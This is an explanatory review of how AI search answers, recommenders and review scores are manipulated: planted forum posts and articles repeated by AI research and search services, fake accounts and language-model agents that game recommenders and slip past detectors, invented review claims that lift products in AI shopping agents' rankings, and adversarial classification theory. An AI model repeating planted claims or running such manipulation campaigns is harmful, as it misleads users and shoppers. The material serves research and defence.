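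Results varied widely by topic. Co-STORM mentioned a fake brunch place in 89% of the runs where it saw the added text, but a fake cryptocurrency in only 30%, and STORM never mentioned the cryptocurrency. Questions about weight-loss supplements never led to an altered page, probably because health authorities' sites dominate those results. In a later test with a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, a nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of reports.

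These percentages may not hold for commercial products. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may repeat planted claims less often. The researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums, and they didn't test how long a planted comment would survive Reddit's moderators. They declined to attack OpenAI's and Google's research agents because that would have meant publishing false material, but they did count those agents' sources. Public posts made up 12% of the citations from Google's agent and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, so exposure depends heavily on how a company builds its product.

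### Measurements on live services

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published test material on the live web. They studied ten AI search services in March and April 2026, including ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and several Chinese ones. They first recorded which sites each service cited. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 21% to 71% of citations, depending on the service. Of 22 publishing platforms linked to commonly cited sites, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

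The team then posted articles about an invented concept, an opinion and an invented product, each containing distinctive details that it could recognise later. Eight of the ten services cited the articles on the invented concept within a week. Among the answers each service gave from its first citation onwards, 63% cited an article on the concept and 32% repeated one of its made-up details. For the opinion, which already had plenty of coverage online, 19% cited an article and 3.5% repeated a detail. For the product, 36% cited an article but only 5% repeated a detail.

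An AI-written answer can cite a planted article without repeating its claims. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated their details. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated something from one. In a further test with ten other invented topics, the figures were 32% and 29%. The attack seems to work best where there is little else to retrieve, as with the hot dogs, although the team warns that its topics differed in other ways too.

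The site an article appeared on mattered more than the number of articles published. In five matched comparisons, a single article on a site that the services often cited always showed up before the matching article on a site they rarely cited. One self-hosted blog with 40 posts got no citations in a week. Publishing 20 articles instead of one on an often-cited site was associated with only about five times as many citations.

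Companies already sell manipulation of AI-written answers. The team paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic, and 13 posts were online 28 minutes later. Within another hour, Doubao, a Chinese AI service, had cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. The purchase shows how little an attempt can cost, but a single case can't show how often such services succeed.

### The May 2026 policy change

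Google responded to this kind of manipulation on 15 May 2026 by extending its definition of spam. The definition had covered techniques that manipulate search systems "into ranking content highly". It now covers "featuring content prominently" and gives attempts to manipulate AI responses as an example. Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google calls the change a clarification in its *Latest documentation updates*. It added no new offences, but cloaking, link spam and mass-produced pages now break the rules whether they target a list of links or an AI answer.

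The change covers AI answers within Google Search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not other companies' chatbots. Google published a guide the same day that warns against making a separate page for every search Google's models might run. The guide is milder about paying for or inventing "mentions" of a product around the web, saying that these are not "as helpful as it might seem" because other systems block spam.

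Google's usual penalties don't work well against planted comments. Google can demote a spammer's website, but it can hardly demote Reddit over one comment, and the promoted product's own site may have broken no rules. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, also cited the Cornell Tech paper as evidence that the policy is hard to enforce at the source. Motive is just as hard to prove, because an AI answer shows the address of the page it cites but not who paid for the page, and an enthusiastic customer might write the same sentence as a paid promoter.

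Software doesn't reliably detect the planted text either. Zhang and colleagues ran three standard detectors on 300 search excerpts with planted text and 300 clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted text was also smoother than text real people had written, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would remove the genuine posts first. These detectors relied on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers estimated that having a modern model check each public post would add only 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, but they didn't report how well it would work.

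They also tried comparing finished reports. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions within the same topic resembled each other. They concluded that this kind of filtering doesn't work, but the comparison is weak. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer.

The bluntest defence is to ignore public posts altogether. Zhang and colleagues say this makes reports worse, but when they tried it on Co-STORM, the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue the score doesn't capture what forums add, such as first-hand experience. That is plausible, particularly for questions like how to cancel a subscription, but they haven't measured it.

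Removing a planted page helps only gradually. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later. The researchers suggest looking for patterns across many posts, such as an account that suddenly changes subject or near-identical articles that appear on several sites within minutes. These patterns don't prove that somebody paid for a post, but they could help people decide which cases to examine first.

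Forum moderators already do some of that work. After an early version of the Cornell Tech paper appeared, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were planting posts there to influence AI answers, and they changed how they moderate the forum.

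## How recommendations and review scores are gamed

Suppose a kettle has 20 honest ratings that average 3.2 stars. Ten fake five-star ratings would raise the average to 3.8, because the total would rise from 64 stars over 20 ratings to 114 over 30. If the kettle had 2,000 honest ratings with the same 3.2 average, ten fakes would raise it only to 3.21, and the seller would need 1,000 fakes to reach 3.8.

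Manipulating a recommender can take far fewer fake accounts than manipulating an average review score, because a recommender gives most weight to accounts whose tastes resemble the user's. An attacker can give a fake account whatever tastes seem useful.

### How a fake account becomes a neighbour

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from other people's behaviour. Matrix factorisation is one form of it. In an older and simpler form, the software finds the users most similar to a given person and combines their ratings. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) shows how to game this method, using an invented reader, Alice. The genuine user most like Alice disliked a certain book, so the system predicts that she would give it 2 out of 5. The book's author then adds three fake accounts, which rate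 other books much as real readers do and give this one top marks. One of the fakes now resembles Alice more closely than any real reader, and the prediction rises to 5.

Practical systems consult more than one neighbour. In the version that Mobasher and colleagues used in their experiments, the predicted rating of item i for user u is

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + [Σ sim(u,v) · (r(v,i) − r̄(v))] / Σ |sim(u,v)|

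Both sums run over the 20 users v who are most similar to u. r̄ is a user's average rating, r(v,i) is the rating v gave item i, and sim(u,v) measures how closely two users' ratings agree. If Alice's average is 3 and her 20 equally similar neighbours each rated the book one star below their own averages, the prediction is 2. If fake users replace ten of those neighbours and each rates the book two stars above its own average, the prediction rises to 3.5. This works whether the site has a thousand users or ten million, as long as the fakes resemble Alice more than the people they displace. Other readers have other neighbours, so an attacker who wants to influence many readers needs fakes that resemble many people at once.

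Some systems compare items instead of users. To predict how Alice would rate a book, they use her ratings of other books with a similar pattern of ratings. An attacker can't change Alice's ratings, but can use fake accounts to give high ratings to both the attacker's book and one of her favourites. This makes the two books look similar, so the system is more likely to recommend the attacker's book to her. Matrix factorisation has the same weakness, because fake ratings pull an item's vector towards those of the users the attacker wants to reach.

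Real users can then spread the error without knowing it. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites an experiment in which people's ratings moved towards whatever prediction the system showed them, accurate or not. Those ratings come from genuine accounts and enter the data like any others.

### Promotion, demotion and the classic families

A promotion attack, or "push", tries to get an item recommended to more people, and a demotion attack, or "nuke", to fewer. Lam and Riedl also mention attacks meant to make all of a site's recommendations so bad that its users leave for a competitor.

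Early researchers sorted attacks by what the fake accounts pretend to like. In their 2004 experiments, Lam and Riedl used the first two types below, adding between 25 and 100 fake users to a large set of film ratings. Mobasher and colleagues developed the other two and compared all four.

| Family | What the fake accounts' other ratings look like | What the attacker has to know | Strength, according to Mobasher and colleagues |
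|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the site's overall average | That average | Weak |
| Average | Close to each item's own average | Averages for individual items | Strong when the system compares users, generally weak when it compares items |
| Bandwagon | High marks for best-sellers | Which items are famous | Can succeed when the system compares users, falls short when it compares items |
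| Segment | High marks for the favourites of one group | What that group likes | Strong even when the system compares items |

The segment attack probably makes the most commercial sense. As Mobasher and colleagues point out, a children's fantasy author would rather reach Harry Potter fans than gardeners. Anyone can guess what Harry Potter fans like, so keeping the ratings data secret is a weak defence. O'Mahony et al. (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the data.

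*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) lists two attacks used to demote items, the love/hate attack and the reverse bandwagon attack. The reverse bandwagon attack ties its target to items that many people dislike.

Lam and Riedl also predicted that operators would not notice attacks if they watched their usual measure of quality, the average error across all predictions. An attack on one film among thousands hardly changes that average. A large change in one prediction may not matter either, because a user who looks only at the first ten recommendations won't see an item that climbs from 500th place to 100th. Later studies therefore often report a hit rate, the share of users whose top 10 or top 20 recommendations include the promoted item.

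### Ratings and behaviour

Users who give a star rating state their opinion explicitly, and it can be negative. Many recommenders rely instead on implicit feedback such as views, clicks and purchases, which they may record as 1 if a user interacted with an item and 0 if not.

A system that records only whether users interacted with an item has no equivalent of a one-star rating. If it treats every view as a sign of interest, sending fake viewers to a rival's video can only help the rival, so an attacker who wants to demote the video has to lift other items above it or use a separate signal such as complaints. Promotion is easier than with ratings and reviews, because a fake view doesn't require a made-up opinion and leaves no text for a human reviewer to read. When the same accounts view two items, the system also learns to associate them, as in lists of what other customers looked at. Views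 and likes are sold in bulk, and NATO researchers have bought them to test the platforms' defences.

Some of the rare experiments on live platforms used this kind of signal. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two in its review of earlier work. Xing and colleagues injected fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon, and Yang and colleagues attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. These experiments show that the services were vulnerable when tested, but not that they still are.

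### How few accounts an attack needs

Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a site's users. This has been one reason for optimism, because attacking a site with a million users would take 10,000 fakes, which are expensive to create and hard to hide. Mao and colleagues tried to lower the percentage needed, using offline copies of public data from Amazon, the games shop Steam and the film site MovieLens.

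Their attack uses fake accounts to promote a second item that the intended audience is already inclined to like, and to link the real target to it. In the Amazon book data, with about 22,000 users and 20,700 books, the researchers chose a group of readers with similar tastes and a fairly popular book that the system recommended to none of them. Ten fake accounts got the book into the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the group, and five got it there for 0.38%. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts reached nobody.

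These percentages amount to very few people. The researchers sorted the users into ten such groups, so an average group would have about 2,200 readers. Ten fake accounts would reach about 25 of them, and five would reach about eight. Among a random third of the users, ten fakes reached only 0.40% and five reached 0.01%. In the MovieLens data, three fakes raised a film's hit rate from 5.4% to 6.5%. Mao and colleagues have shown that the old 1% threshold is not a safe limit, but a few extra readers per fake account is a poor return unless each sale is worth a lot.

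The strong link between the two items also makes the fakes somewhat detectable. Mao and colleagues built a simple detector that looks for unusual pairings. In a test on randomly chosen users, it scored 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. When only 30% of the fakes contained the pair, the detector's score fell to 0.61, about the same as for the earlier attack, but the attack's hit rate also dropped from 0.74% to 0.40%.

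One account may be enough to manipulate review scores if it posts early. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a review site with 50 items of known true quality. Simulated users preferred to try items with high displayed averages, then rated them honestly, with some random error. A single malicious reviewer gave two ratings, the maximum to the worst item and the minimum to the best.

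The damage was greatest when items had no honest reviews already, much smaller when they had two, and close to negligible when they had five or ten. A rating counts for more when an item has few others, and in the simulation a high early average also attracted the users who supplied the next ratings. Having a tenth of users prefer items with *low* averages provided most of the available protection, and adding more such users helped little.

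Fujisaki and Yang say that rating many items at once does less harm, because popularity builds on differences between items and this blurs them. They don't show that comparison, so it deserves less weight than their main result. They also suggest that a site hold back popularity cues, or give them less weight, until an item has a modest number of honest reviews, which is sound whether or not the comparison holds. People do respond to early ratings roughly as the model assumes. In a randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), which Fujisaki and Yang cite, small manipulations of early ratings had large effects later on.

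### Fake accounts run by AI agents

The older attacks generate fake accounts from a fixed set of rules, which leaves patterns a detector can find. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses language models instead. One model coordinates a group of fake accounts, each run by an agent, and changes their behaviour during the campaign. When the accounts seem to have no effect on the recommendations, some of them behave like ordinary users for a while or stop altogether.

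This was another offline simulation, on six public datasets including Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens. In the smallest MovieLens set, which has 943 users, an unpopular film appeared in the top ten for 0.18% of test users before the attack. The coordinated agents raised this to 4.0%, while the best earlier attack reached 1.4% with the same number of fake accounts. In a separate test, exposure rose steadily as the number of fake accounts increased from 0.5% to 3% of all users, or about 5 to 28 accounts in a dataset of this size. In one test on the Amazon data, the agents raised an item's exposure from 0.04% to 1.6%.

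Better language models made the attack stronger. Its hit rate was 2.2% with the small model Gemma 2 2B and 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, which more capable models have since overtaken. A campaign took about 24 minutes. Recommendations for genuine users stayed nearly as accurate as before, so Lam and Riedl's warning against relying on overall accuracy still applies.

The detection results are more worrying but harder to interpret. On the same MovieLens data, five detectors caught 62% to 92% of the accounts from three earlier attacks, but only 30% to 35% of the coordinated ones. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if roughly a third to a half of the accounts in these tests were fake. On a real site where 1% of accounts are fake, precision would be much lower for both the new attack and the old ones. The drop in recall is the more useful finding, because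 recall doesn't depend directly on the share of accounts that are fake.

### Reviews that AI shopping agents read

A shopper who asks an AI agent for a good air fryer may never see the star ratings, because the agent searches the shop, reads the reviews and ranks the products itself. Text planted in those reviews can therefore influence the agent's choice, much as planted forum comments influence AI-written search answers.

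Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, tested this on data copied from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao, without changing anything on the live sites. They collected 2,085 products in 20 categories, with 131,459 reviews. For each category, they took the product that the AI model ranked last, typically out of 52, added text to some of its reviews and asked for a new ranking.

| Share of the product's reviews with an invented claim | Places gained, GPT-5.5 | Places gained, Qwen3.5 | Places gained with the defence, GPT-5.5 | Places gained with the defence, Qwen3.5 |
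|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| 60% | 28 | 33 | 13 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 44 | 14 | 16 |

In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 moved the last of about 52 products to roughly 12th place. Gushing sentences that described no feature of the product also raised its rank, and the more of them the researchers added, the higher it rose. Such sentences are hard to filter out as suspicious because genuine customers often write them. In a sample of ordinary reviews, only about 20% of the text described anything concrete about the product or service.

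The largest numbers overstate what an attacker could do. Hou and colleagues added sentences to existing reviews, but a seller can't edit customers' reviews and would have to add new ones. The average product had 63 reviews, so the 20% condition means planting text in about 13 of them. A broker could plausibly supply that many reviews, and a gain of 13 places would matter to a product in the middle of the list. The planted text wouldn't help a product that the shop's own search never returned, because the agent can rank only the products it retrieves.

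Warning the model about manipulation made little difference, reducing the maximum gain with GPT-5.5 from 40 places to 37. Hou and colleagues' own defence works better. It discards text that describes nothing concrete, then merges claims that say the same thing, so fifty reviews calling a fan quiet count once. This nearly eliminated the effect of empty praise, which moved the product only two places even when every review contained it. The defence limits the effect of repetition but, as they acknowledge, doesn't check facts. An invented claim in 20% of reviews, a realistic share, still raised the product 10 places with GPT-5.5, compared with 13 without the defence.

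Counting each claim once defends against large numbers of fake reviews, but it could increase the influence of a single one. If 200 buyers say the fan is noisy and one fake reviewer says it is quiet, the agent sees one claim on each side. Keeping a rough count of the independent buyers behind each claim would help, but deciding which buyers are independent again requires detecting fake accounts.

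### What the simulations leave out

All four recent studies ran offline and left out most of the obstacles a real attacker would meet, such as the cost of opening accounts, limits on how many one device can register, and checks on the timing of account activity. Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms. They also assumed that the attacker could obtain part of the platform's data, and gave the attack half of each dataset.

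Other omissions make the attacks look weaker than they might be. Fujisaki and Yang's simulated users reacted to the ratings they saw, but the other three studies measured an item's position without modelling how ordinary users would respond to it. On a live site, those responses would feed the next round of recommendations and could amplify the attack's initial effect or cancel it. The hit rates are best used to compare attacks under the same conditions, not to predict what an attack would achieve on Amazon.

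### The market for fake reviews

Most people who manipulate ratings for money can pay for reviews, so they don't need a clever algorithm. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a study of this market for the campaign group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes customers ranging from overseas Amazon vendors of cheap, low-quality goods to professional practices in Canada that want a better Google rating.

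Sellers often recruit reviewers through Facebook groups, offering free products or commissions in return for five-star ratings. Brokers also run specialised websites that direct individuals or bots. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes clients paying a small fee for each good rating of their own product or bad rating of a competitor's. Free products are especially hard for the shop to detect as payment. If the reviewer orders the item normally and the seller refunds the price outside the shop, the shop's records show a real purchase.

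Giving away products in return for reviews can also be cheap for the seller. Suppose the kettle with 20 honest ratings averaging 3.2 costs $8 to make. Giving away 50 kettles in return for five-star reviews costs $400 and raises the average to about 4.5. If the new rating brings 200 extra sales at a profit of $5 each, the seller is $600 ahead. The calculation would change if the shop were likely to catch the seller and ban the product.

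Nobody can measure the size of this trade directly, because successful fake reviews go undetected. Academic papers sometimes claim more than their sources support. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* says that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay suffer attacks daily, and cites Lam and Riedl as one of three references. Lam and Riedl reported that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and that eBay was continually dealing with users who bought good feedback or cheated in other ways. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* names Sony as another victim, but according to Lam and Riedl, Sony Pictures was the culprit and admitted in 2001 that it had promoted its films with quotations from critics who didn't exist.

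There is better evidence that reviews influence what people buy. Osborne cites surveys in which about 70% of consumers said reviews weighed heavily in their decisions. Shoppers misled by fake reviews may buy a poor product or, in the worst cases, a dangerous one. Honest sellers lose customers to competitors whose goods are no better, and because they have little recourse, some will be tempted to buy reviews themselves. Measuring these losses would require knowing what shoppers would have bought without the fake reviews.

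Osborne says that awareness campaigns do little to protect shoppers from fake reviews, although they help with many other kinds of online fraud. This is plausible, since a shopper sees only a few reviews of each product and can't check who wrote them. The shop can compare accounts, orders and dates across millions of reviews. Some platforms have also sued brokers who sell fake reviews.

Whether online shops do enough to stop fake reviews is in dispute. Their rules forbid them, but a marketplace that takes a share of each sale can profit when fake reviews raise a product's rating and sales, at least until customers stop trusting the ratings. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews and ratings, and its documents show that it is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. As of late October 2026, the investigation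 was open and the Bureau had made no finding against the company.

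## Why learning from data is not enough against adaptive adversaries

Even a shop that wanted to remove every fake review would struggle if it relied only on a classifier trained on past examples. Brokers would see which of their reviews disappeared and write the next batch differently. An opponent who changes tactics in response to the defence is called an adaptive adversary.

Learning alone is not enough because it relies on future data resembling past data, and deploying a model gives adversaries a reason to change the data. Retraining can respond to a new tactic only after examples of it appear in the data, and by then the tactic has usually worked on somebody.

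### How using a model changes its data

Suppose that 80% of a site's known fake reviews come from accounts less than a week old, but only 5% of its honest reviews do. A classifier trained on these reviews will rely heavily on account age, which will work at first. Engineers normally test a classifier on reviews held back from training. Those reviews date from the same months as the training reviews, so the test can't show how well the classifier will work once brokers change their habits.

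Account age was a good clue to whether a review was fake only because brokers selling fake reviews had no reason to wait. Once the site deletes reviews from new accounts, a broker can open accounts in January and use them in March. The site then accepts the fake reviews but still deletes one from a real customer who has just joined to complain about a broken kettle.

Data also change for reasons unrelated to manipulation, such as fashions and seasons, and some learning methods can follow that kind of drift. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that these methods allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier itself. A better filter for fake reviews, for example, gives brokers a reason to change the reviews. The paper already listed web search among the fields with this kind of arms race.

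How much the delay in retraining matters depends on whether a tactic earns back its cost before the site blocks it. Suppose a broker spends $300 preparing a new tactic, which then earns $100 a day until it is blocked. If the site takes 14 days to notice the tactic, label examples and retrain, the broker makes a profit of $1,100, more than enough to pay for the next one. If the site takes two days, the broker loses $100. Retraining always comes after a tactic has first succeeded, but it may still come soon enough to make manipulation unprofitable.

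### Late, poisoned and missing labels

Labeling which reviews are fake usually takes longer than retraining the model. A site may retrain its model overnight but may not discover that a review was fake until a buyer complains or somebody finds the broker's recruitment group. Until then, the successful fakes are labeled as honest reviews in the training data. Retraining more often on those labels only makes the model more confident that such reviews are honest.

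Outsiders can also supply misleading training examples on purpose, which is known as poisoning. Fake-profile attacks on recommenders do this with ratings. On a site that uses complaints as training labels, a seller could report a rival's honest reviews as fake so that the classifier learns to distrust similar reviews.

Blocking creates a different gap in the data. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 reviews in a week, of which 300 are honest. Unless the reviewers complain, the site has no record of those 300 mistakes, and the next model learns from a log that omits them. Ranking systems have the same problem, because a page that falls to the tenth screen of results gets hardly any clicks, which leaves little evidence that it belonged higher.

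One remedy is to check a random sample of the reviews the filter blocked. Out of 50, about 15 would turn out to be honest, which is enough to show that something is badly wrong. What the operator can learn then depends on which reviews it checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses a related case, in which a firm learns how much people gain from faking only through the claims it audits.

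### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between a filter, which loses by making mistakes, and a spammer, who pays for each change to a message. Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words. In simplified form,

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the sum runs over the words in the message. A word eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 2.1, and a word eight times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. A spammer can therefore cancel three words typical of spam by adding three equally typical of legitimate mail, while keeping the whole sales pitch.

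In a test on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. After a simulated spammer added up to 20 well-chosen words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481.

A second filter took the spammer's strategy into account. It estimated how likely each incoming message was to be a disguised version of more obvious spam. It missed only 93 of the altered messages and flagged no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the second filter missed 164.

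This is an impressive recovery without human help, but the conditions were favorable. The second filter was built with knowledge of which changes the spammer could make, how much effort each took and how the spammer would choose among them. It also learned from clean training data. If a real spammer had put the sales pitch in a picture, the filter would have been designed to detect the wrong changes.

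The game never settled down in further rounds, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added words that the filter treated as innocent, so those words became common in spam and the filter stopped treating them that way. The spammer then dropped them, and the filter began to treat them as innocent again. The strategy-aware filter still beat the ordinary one in every round.

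Dalvi and colleagues concluded that classifiers facing adaptive adversaries "will always require regular human intervention", and suggested letting people add new features in each round. They based this judgement on how resourceful adversaries are. Their experiment didn't test it, because no person took part in any round.

### Learning about a filter by probing it

The simulated spammer knew exactly how the filter worked, which real ones rarely do. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could discover just by submitting items and seeing which ones passed. An attacker doesn't need a copy of the whole model to succeed. One accepted item that is close enough to the intended one will do. Lowd and Meek measure closeness by cost:

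cost(x) = Σ a(i) · |x(i) − x\*(i)|

Here x\* is the item the attacker would ideally send, x is the disguised version, and a(i) is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, deleting the product's name would cost more than deleting most other words.

Their main results concern linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the features are continuous, an attacker who starts with one accepted and one rejected item can estimate the weights by finding the points at which the classification changes. The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the number of features, so a model with many features is not much safer than one with few.

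With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, even finding out which features matter can be computationally intractable. But if all changes are equally difficult to make, the attacker can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. A model may therefore be easy to fool even if outsiders can't fully understand it.

A filter that accepts only two exact messages out of an astronomical number resists probing, because someone who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. But a review site could not use such a filter, because a useful one has to accept many different honest items, and an attacker can imitate any of them.

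Operators can make probing slower and harder by limiting new accounts or delaying decisions. Keeping the formula secret also helps for a while, but Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) observe in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy is not a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

### A test on hired workers

*Man vs. Machine*, a 2014 study, shows how much an attacker's knowledge matters. Chinese websites paid people to follow customers' accounts and repost advertisements on the social network Weibo. Puzzles designed to keep out bots were useless because the workers were human. Wang, Wang and colleagues used job records published by the websites to identify 28,947 active Weibo accounts that belonged to workers.

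The workers' accounts looked ordinary in many ways. More than 75% had been active for at least a year, and most had more followers than accounts they followed. But they tended to post in rapid bursts, and other users seldom commented on their posts. The best detector used 35 such measures and was 95% accurate on test sets in which half the accounts belonged to workers. It was 99% accurate for workers who had done more than 100 jobs, who made up 8.9% of the workforce and completed 90% of the jobs.

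The team then simulated workers who disguised themselves by changing some of the 35 measures to values typical of ordinary users.

| How the workers chose what to change | Measures changed | Share who escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for each worker, with full knowledge of the detector | 1 | 20–50%, depending on the detector |
| Best choice for each worker, with full knowledge of the detector | 5 | 99% |
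| One best set for everybody, with full knowledge of the detector | 15 | 99% |
| Measures on which the worker differed most from ordinary users | 15 | Up to 98%, against the weakest detector |
| At random | 15 | Under 40% |

Wang and colleagues call the realistic attacks much less effective, which is true of workers who can change only a few things. But the fourth row is not very reassuring, because those workers knew only their own accounts and what ordinary users were like. The detectors that specialised in the busiest workers were also easier to evade, because they were tuned to extreme behaviour and workers only had to act slightly more normally.

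The websites could also have poisoned the training data by listing ordinary Weibo accounts in their job records. When the researchers mixed in nearly as many ordinary accounts as real workers, the share of ordinary users wrongly flagged rose by over 10 percentage points for the two detectors based on decision trees and by under 5 points for the most resistant detector.

Another simulation gave a result that supports retraining. The websites made all their workers imitate ordinary users on every measure in one category, and the researchers trained the detectors on the altered accounts. The error rate rose by no more than about 4 points, because the workers still differed from ordinary users in other ways. Some of those differences would have been expensive to remove. For example, giving workers friends who reply to their posts is harder than making them pause between jobs.

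All the attacks were simulated on one social network, on the assumption that every change was equally hard to make and independent of the others. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how detectors in use today would perform. In other settings too, knowledge of the detector probably helps attackers, and some measures are probably hard to fake.

### What a higher threshold does to honest people

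Spam research usually assumes that only spammers disguise themselves. The model by Hardt and colleagues also covers honest people who respond to a rule. In their example, children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents who find out can then acquire books that nobody reads, just to raise the number.

In the model, one player publishes a rule for accepting people, knowing what it costs them to change. The other player, a person subject to the rule, sees it and changes whenever the gain exceeds the cost. The first player wants to judge people as they were before they changed.

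Suppose a review site gives a "trusted" badge to accounts with a score of at least 5, but only accounts whose original score is at least 5 deserve it. The badge is worth 1 to its holder, and raising the score costs 1 per unit. Everyone whose original score is above 4 but below 5 will therefore raise it to 5 to get the badge. The site could respond by raising the threshold to 6.

| Original score | Deserves the badge? | Result with a threshold of 5 | Result with a threshold of 6 |
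|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4.5 | No | Pays 0.5 and passes | Rejected |
| 5.5 | Yes | Passes free | Pays 0.5 and passes |
| 6.5 | Yes | Passes free | Passes free |

The higher threshold makes the badge accurate again, but honest accounts between 5 and 6 now have to reach 6 to keep it. If there are 1,000 of them, spread evenly, the burden on each averages 0.5, or half of what the badge is worth. That assumes they all know the rule and are willing to do what it requires. If 400 are not, they lose the badge, although they deserve it as much as before. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves more generally that raising a threshold never reduces the burden on qualified people and can increase it.

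The outcome is worse if cheats can spend less than honest accounts to raise their scores. If bulk software lets cheats spend 0.5 per unit, they can climb two units, and the site has to set the threshold at 7 to keep them out. Honest accounts still spend 1 per unit and can climb only one, so those that start between 5 and 6 no longer pass. The operator has to accept some cheats or reject some honest people, and no amount of extra training data on this one score will change that.

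Hardt and colleagues also found a large class of costs for which a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule. In this class, the cost of a change is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one, or zero if that is negative. Moving from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that small changes can't improve is intractable under a similar assumption. These are worst-case results, so a particular site may still be able to find a good rule for its own users.

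Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 tips about local places from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily change the length of a message but loses income by removing a link. Once simulated spammers gamed the system even slightly, the method beat a standard classifier, even when its assumptions about what spammers could easily change were somewhat wrong.

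### Where automation can hold

The same arithmetic can favour the defence. If raising a score costs cheats 4 per unit, they can climb only a quarter of a unit, so a threshold of 5.25 keeps them out and no honest account pays more than 0.25. A signal is especially useful if honest people produce it without trying, as when they talk to friends online, while cheats have to pay for it. An operator could leave most of the work to software if it had enough such signals, or if retraining blocked a new tactic before the broker recovered the investment (three days in the earlier example).

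Checking can make a cheap fake expensive. Most theory gives the operator only a scoring rule, so a feature that people can easily fake has to lose weight. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add audits. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential for 0.6 or invent some assets for 0.2. Being caught instead of accepted costs the applicant 2, so the full price of inventing assets is

0.2 + (chance of detection) × 2

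If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs the applicant 0.3, which is less than earning the credential. If it detects 40%, faking costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same when the lender detects 20% of fakes. Checking beyond that point deters nobody else in this example and adds false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore argue that an operator should check just enough to deter faking, rather than as much as it can.

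The strongest case against automation is therefore limited. Learning from logs can work well as long as someone keeps finding signals that are hard to fake and obtaining fresh, reliable labels. When opponents invent a new tactic, the logs may contain neither such signals nor reliable labels for it.

### What a person can add

People can collect evidence that is not in the logs. Wang and colleagues noted that if the job websites hid their records, defenders could join as customers, offer a job and see which accounts carried it out. That would provide correct labels for accounts that the existing detector had classified as ordinary.

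People can also give a classifier new inputs. Suppose an investigator learns that a broker tells reviewers to post exactly five days after delivery. A classifier with no record of delivery dates can't detect this pattern, however many reviews it is trained on. An engineer can add the number of days between delivery and review, and the classifier can then learn how much weight to give it. The broker will eventually vary the delay, so the advantage is temporary.

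Neither contribution strictly requires a human, since an AI agent could also join a broker's group or propose a new feature. What matters is that the information comes from a source the opponent hasn't already shaped to fit the detector.

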